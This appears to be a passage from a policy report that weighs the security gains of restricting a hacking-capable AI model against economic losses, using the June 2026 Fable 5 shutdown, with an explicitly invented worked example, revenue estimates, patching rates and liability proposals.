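Its case for openness was practical. Outsiders can examine a published model for flaws, and academics can study safety without a company's permission. Small businesses get a capable model without paying to develop one. One group of researchers used the weights of a small model, Mistral 7B, to adapt it with a tenth of the computing power previously needed. An open-weight model also lets the hospital's programmer keep the booking software's source code in the building. A foreign hospital would keep its model even if Washington issued another order like the one in June.

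NTIA expected restrictions to push talent and investment abroad and to miss some harms, such as fake sexual images, which people already made with models well below the 10-billion-parameter threshold for "dual-use". Monitoring also had drawbacks, including intrusive disclosures and high costs for the government, and the agency acknowledged that it could waste money if done badly.

In 2024, a model that could break into a hardened company network by itself was hypothetical. By December 2026, AISI had tested two such models. The evidence on biological risk changed less over the same period, so the case for restricting open weights is stronger for hacking than for biology. Data filtering is also less able to remove hacking skills than biological knowledge before a model is published.

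Open-weight models have also become more popular, according to Vagle, and the leading ones trail the best closed models by only several months. If Anthropic's June forecast is right, many other companies will match Mythos Preview by next summer. If one of them publishes its model's weights, intruders will have permanent access to capabilities that Anthropic in April considered too dangerous for general release.

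This short gap makes monitoring more useful in one way, because tests of closed models now give governments a few months' warning of what open models will probably be able to do. The warning helps only if people fix their software in that time, and open-source maintainers already have a large backlog of reported flaws.

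## Comparing security gains with economic losses

A restriction on a model gives defenders time and costs ordinary users something every day it lasts. Its security benefit ends when attackers can get a comparable model somewhere else. Suppose a restriction lasts T months, and attackers would need L months to get an equally capable model without working safeguards, perhaps from a rival or as open weights. If the restriction prevents harm worth h in each month that it works, the security gain is:

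h × min(T, L)

The term min(T, L) means whichever of the two is shorter. A year-long restriction on something attackers will have in three months brings three months of benefit. The cost runs for the whole year:

V × s × T + D

V is the monthly value of legitimate use, s is the share of that use that the restriction blocks, and D is the value of the defensive work that people can't do without the model. V should include only the value the model adds over the next best model, since a programmer who loses Fable 5 can still use Opus 4.8.

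### A worked example

All the numbers here are invented. Suppose legitimate use of a new model is worth $500 million a month, and an unrestricted release would let attackers do $400 million of harm a month. A government could choose among three policies:

- It withdraws the model completely for three months. This blocks all use, prevents all the harm and costs defenders $50 million a month in lost work.
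- It requires a classifier that blocks one domain, cybersecurity, for a year. This blocks 4% of legitimate use, prevents three-quarters of the harm and costs defenders $20 million a month.
- It lets only defenders use the model for one month. This blocks 90% of legitimate use, prevents all the harm and costs defenders nothing.

| Policy | Total cost | Net gain if the lag is six months | Net gain if the lag is one month |
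| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full withdrawal, three months | $1,650 million | −$450 million | −$1,250 million |
| Classifier, twelve months | $480 million | +$1,320 million | −$180 million |
| Defenders only, one month | $450 million | −$50 million | −$50 million |

With a six-month lag, the classifier is easily worth using, because it prevents $300 million of harm a month for six months and blocks little legitimate use. Full withdrawal costs more than it saves at any lag, because each month costs $550 million and prevents at most $400 million of harm.

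With a one-month lag, defenders-only access becomes the least bad choice. The classifier now produces a net loss only because it stays on for eleven months after attackers have an alternative. If the government lifted it after one month, the net gain would be $260 million. A restriction therefore needs a review date that depends on what attackers can get elsewhere.

The calculation so far assumes that defenders fix nothing during their month with the model. If they instead repair enough software to cut harm by 40% over the other eleven months of the year, that saves another $1,760 million, and defenders-only access has the largest net gain at either lag, at $1,710 million. The savings from repairs continue after rivals catch up, because attackers can't exploit a repaired flaw whichever model they use. Repairs would have to cut later harm by just over 1% to cover the net cost of the month,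 and by about 31% for defenders-only access to beat the classifier at a six-month lag.

A developer can also restrict access first and rely on classifiers later. Anthropic roughly did this when it gave Mythos Preview to defenders in April and released Fable 5 with classifiers in June.

### How long the lag lasts

The usual estimate is that competitors will match a leading AI model within a few months. *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, a May 2026 paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, expects a freely available open-weight model to match a new best-in-class closed model in that time. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, which draws on the company's data about business spending, also puts open models "only a few months behind". In June, Anthropic forecast a longer gap of 6 to 12 months before many other companies matched Mythos Preview.

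The first two estimates cover general performance, but the lag that matters here is in one dangerous skill. An open model could match a closed one at everyday programming and still fail on a hardened network, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. The lag also depends on the attacker. A foreign intelligence service might steal a model or build its own, while a criminal group probably has to wait for open weights.

For some abilities, the lag is zero because other models already have them. If the June bypass exposed only vulnerabilities that the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could also find, as Anthropic says, the order brought no security gain, however harmful those vulnerabilities were. If the bypass opened up Fable 5's stronger abilities, as David Sacks claimed, the lag could have been months, and the gain was whatever harm the order prevented over 19 days.

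The value of h is the weakest part of the calculation. The government has published nothing that outsiders could use to estimate it for June, and an average month can be a poor guide when most of the risk comes from a small chance of a very large attack. It is easier to estimate the order's cost and then work out how much harm it had to prevent to justify that cost.

### What the June shutdown cost

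Customers adopted Fable 5 quickly. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), which covers a service that routes companies' requests to many models, reports that by its fourth day Fable 5 was getting 22 requests for every 100 sent to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 then went offline for the rest of June.

Anthropic's business held up well by the broader measures. Its share of spending on Vercel's service fell from 65% in May to 61% in June, but it had also been about 61% in April. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) found that the share of American businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 percentage points in June, to 42.4%, while OpenAI's share barely changed.

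*How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (Slash, 2026), based on card payments by Slash's customers, looks much worse for Anthropic. Anthropic's share of AI spending was 47.6% in June, just behind OpenAI's, compared with 67.9% in July. But total AI spending in the data more than doubled between the two months, so payments to Anthropic roughly tripled. The return of one model that had been on sale for four days can hardly explain that increase. Slash also warns that occasional large bills affect its figures.

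The lost sales can be roughly estimated. In the first month after Fable 5 came back, it accounted for 6% of the tokens that businesses in Ramp's sample bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on its models. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing to go public, reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, up 45% from the second quarter, which implies second-quarter revenue of about $11.6 billion. If Fable 5 would have earned the same 11.4% of revenue during the 19 days, the sales at stake were about $280 million to $400 million.

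Anthropic probably lost much less than that, because many customers would have paid to use Opus 4.8 instead. Ramp also thinks its sample overstates how widely businesses use Fable 5. But a launch month might have been busier than July.

To break even at a cost of $400 million, the order needed a 4% chance of preventing an attack that would have done $10 billion of damage. It isn't absurd for an official to claim that chance when a model has strong hacking skills, but the claim is hard to believe if a free Chinese model could do the same things.

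The GPT-5.6 preview allows a similar estimate. According to a news report quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI's annualised revenue rose 35% during the third quarter to over $40 billion, an increase the report linked to the model's launch. If GPT-5.6 caused the whole increase, the 13-day delay cost OpenAI about $370 million in revenue, though it presumably earned much of that later.

Investors had more to fear from another ban than from the lost sales. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compared one forecaster's estimates before and after the ban. The median forecast for Anthropic's stock market value stayed near $1.1 trillion, but the low end of the range fell from $750 billion to $627 billion. After the government lifted the ban, the low end recovered only to about $720 billion, because the forecaster reasoned that investors now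 knew Washington could switch off the company's best product. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than forecast in June.

Anthropic's prospectus warns investors that government actions, including the June controls, could recur and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The prospectus also mentions possible "material revenue losses", but these relate to the Pentagon's actions in February, not the June controls.

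Growth slowed in the third quarter, and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company returned to an operating loss. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to other causes, including stronger competition, unpopular models and Fable 5's data-retention terms. Customers who refuse those terms are also an economic loss from security, but they don't appear in counts of blocked requests.

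### What the revenue figures leave out

Revenue is a poor measure of V. A hospital may save far more than it pays for a model, and it would lose those savings if it lost the model. Falling prices also distort the measure. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the effective price of a million tokens has dropped 41% from its March peak, so the same spending now buys much more work. Productivity statistics would be a better guide, but CNAS notes that economists still dispute what the national figures show about AI.

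Business demand for the best model has been weaker than the reaction in June might suggest. In July, businesses in Ramp's data spent about three-quarters as much on Fable 5 as on GPT-5.6 Sol, although Fable 5's price was about twice as high. The next best model was evidently good enough for many of them. This reduces the economic loss from restricting only the strongest model, but the spending data are little help in estimating the loss to the few customers, such as security teams, who need it.

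Some customers also face costs that don't appear in Anthropic's accounts. Greenberg Traurig warns that a company may have to check which of its foreign staff can access an export-controlled model. A company could spend months building these access controls for a model that officials release again after 19 days.

The order also took Mythos 5 away from vetted defenders for two weeks, until Lutnick's second letter. Anthropic's other models stayed available, which must have limited the damage, but cutting off the people who repair software was the least defensible part of the policy.

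### How fast people repair software

The example's most hopeful result depended on defenders using their month well. Anthropic's count of flaws in open-source software suggests that volunteers can't patch them nearly fast enough. Between 22 May and 2 November, the number of flaws it knew maintainers had patched rose by 532, or about three a day, while it reported about 21 new ones a day. At that patching rate, the 4,458 reported flaws without a known patch in November would take nearly four years to clear, even if nobody found any more.

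The count is imperfect, and maintainers may fix the worst flaws first, which would reduce the remaining danger faster than the count. Even so, at this rate they repair about 100 flaws in one month, and it would be optimistic to assume that this cuts harm by 40%.

Companies with paid engineers patch flaws much faster than volunteers do. Anthropic's business customers patched about 100 flaws a day over three weeks. A month of early access is therefore worth a lot to a browser maker or a bank, and less to a volunteer who already has more reports than they have time to handle.

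### Revenue and the American lead

Opponents often argue that restrictions weaken security by reducing revenue for the companies that keep the United States ahead. Frontier models are expensive. *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports nearly $900 billion in spending commitments, and *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic couldn't meet bills of that size if customers stopped paying.

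A few hundred million dollars of sales is small compared with the $131 billion that Anthropic had on hand by Mowshowitz's count, most of it from investors. A short restriction threatens the lead only if it makes investors or customers doubt that the company can sell its next model.

CNAS points out that a model commands its highest prices for only a few months, until a better closed model or a comparable open one appears. If that period is four months, a one-month restriction removes a quarter of it. When competitors catch up quickly, a restriction therefore provides less security, and each month of delay costs the developer a larger share of its potential earnings.

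According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic also warned in its filing that tighter rules in the West could let competitors in less regulated places innovate and grow faster. A company has an obvious interest in telling regulators this, but Anthropic had less reason to exaggerate it in a document meant to sell shares.

### Foreign buyers and foreign staff

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that foreign customers learned from the June order to avoid American AI. The Chinese laboratory Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, the day after the order and advertised it as free of borders. The Japanese company Sakana promoted a model as one without "the risk of export controls". The law firm Cravath (2026) reports that President Macron of France suggested at the G7 summit that Europeans would not buy American models if they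 feared that Washington might cut them off.

Z.ai must have started training GLM-5.2 before the order, so the order affected the model's advertising more than the model itself. Daily use of GLM-5.2 on Vercel's service grew about fiftyfold in two weeks, but from the very low level of a new release, and the model cost about a fifth as much as Opus 4.8.

Open-weight models were already spreading because they were cheaper. Vercel reports that their share of tokens on its service rose from 11% in April to 29% in June and 36% in July. Their share of spending more than doubled in July, to nearly 9%, after Fable 5 had returned. Lost trust might explain some of that increase, but lower prices are a simpler explanation. In Ramp's June data, 93% of the businesses using platforms that serve open and Chinese models were also paying Anthropic.

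Ramp tracks American businesses, though, and the argument is mainly about foreign ones. Ministries and large banks change suppliers slowly, so the effect could take years to appear. American satellite makers lost foreign customers to European rivals under the 1999 export rules, although the number is unsettled.

Graylin and Rosenwasser also say that a ban on foreign nationals locks most engineers at the leading laboratories out of their own models, because up to 70% of technical staff were born abroad. This overstates the problem, since many immigrant engineers are US citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover. But losing even a tenth of a safety team could delay repairs to the safeguards that the government was worried about.

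### Risks that the buyer doesn't pay for

These arguments concern the losses from restricting a model, but selling one can also harm people who had no part in the sale. If an intruder uses a model to break into a hospital's network, the patients suffer, while the developer keeps the subscription fee. Economists call this kind of harm an externality. A developer left to the market will tend to spend too little on preventing misuse because others bear the harm.

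Safeguards also cost the developer money. CNAS cites reports that safeguards use 5% to 16% of the computing power needed to run leading models. A competitor that skips them can charge less, and most customers won't notice the difference. CNAS expects businesses and governments to care more about safety than consumers do, because an AI failure can bring them lawsuits or bad publicity. That is encouraging for a company like Anthropic, which earns most of its revenue from businesses. But a bank that wants a reliable model for itself has little reason to pay extra to stop strangers from using the same model to attack somebody else.

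CNAS thinks rigid technical rules would soon be out of date, so it proposes changing what companies have to pay for and disclose. Developers and cloud providers would have to tell CAISI in confidence when they learned that attackers were using their systems against American targets, or when a model crossed certain weapons-related thresholds. This reporting duty, which would cover even models that a company uses only internally, seems the most useful of the proposals because estimating h requires better information about attacks.

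CNAS wants clear legal rules for dividing liability among a model's developer, the company that builds a product on it, and the user. It opposes a blanket exemption like the one that protects social media companies from liability for users' posts. Clear liability would make a developer pay for some of the harm it could have prevented. Liability works less well when the victim can't prove which model an intruder used, or when the damage exceeds what the developer could pay.

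Insurers can't price a risk if nobody knows who would be liable. Some large insurers have started to exclude AI from their general policies. CNAS suggests having independent bodies certify models so that careful companies could pay lower premiums. This could work for common accidents, but it's harder to see how an insurer would set a premium for an attack that has never happened.

The government could also use its purchases to set safety standards that private buyers might copy. But CNAS recognises that a government may want fewer safeguards for its own use, which was the subject of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

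On competition policy, CNAS wants regulators to watch for monopoly, but also to promise that companies can share safety information without being charged with collusion. With a handful of strong developers, customers have alternatives and officials can still meet with all the companies together. A market with hundreds of equal competitors would be much harder to supervise.

Most of these measures would take years, and none would have helped Lutnick on 12 June. Unlike a shutdown, they can reduce harm without taking the model away from anyone, so s stays close to zero.

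### When security goals conflict

The formula combines all harm into one number, which hides a disagreement about whose security counts. CNAS lists three American interests: preventing misuse, keeping AI systems under control, and staying ahead of other countries, particularly China. Racing to stay ahead can lead companies to neglect the first two, but pausing until the models are safe could let a country that doesn't pause take the lead.

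The June order shows how national, economic and societal security can conflict. It was meant to protect national security by keeping a capability from foreign military intelligence. But it put at risk the sales and foreign trust that help fund the American lead, and it took a repair tool from people who keep hospitals and power companies running. A counterintelligence official who called the order a success and a hospital security chief who called it a failure could both be reasonable.

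Better data would narrow that disagreement but not end it. Two officials could accept the same figures for lag, sales and repairs and still disagree about how many days of slower patching at home they would accept to deny a foreign army a model for one day. The Commerce Department made that choice in a private letter in June, without explaining how it had weighed one against the other.
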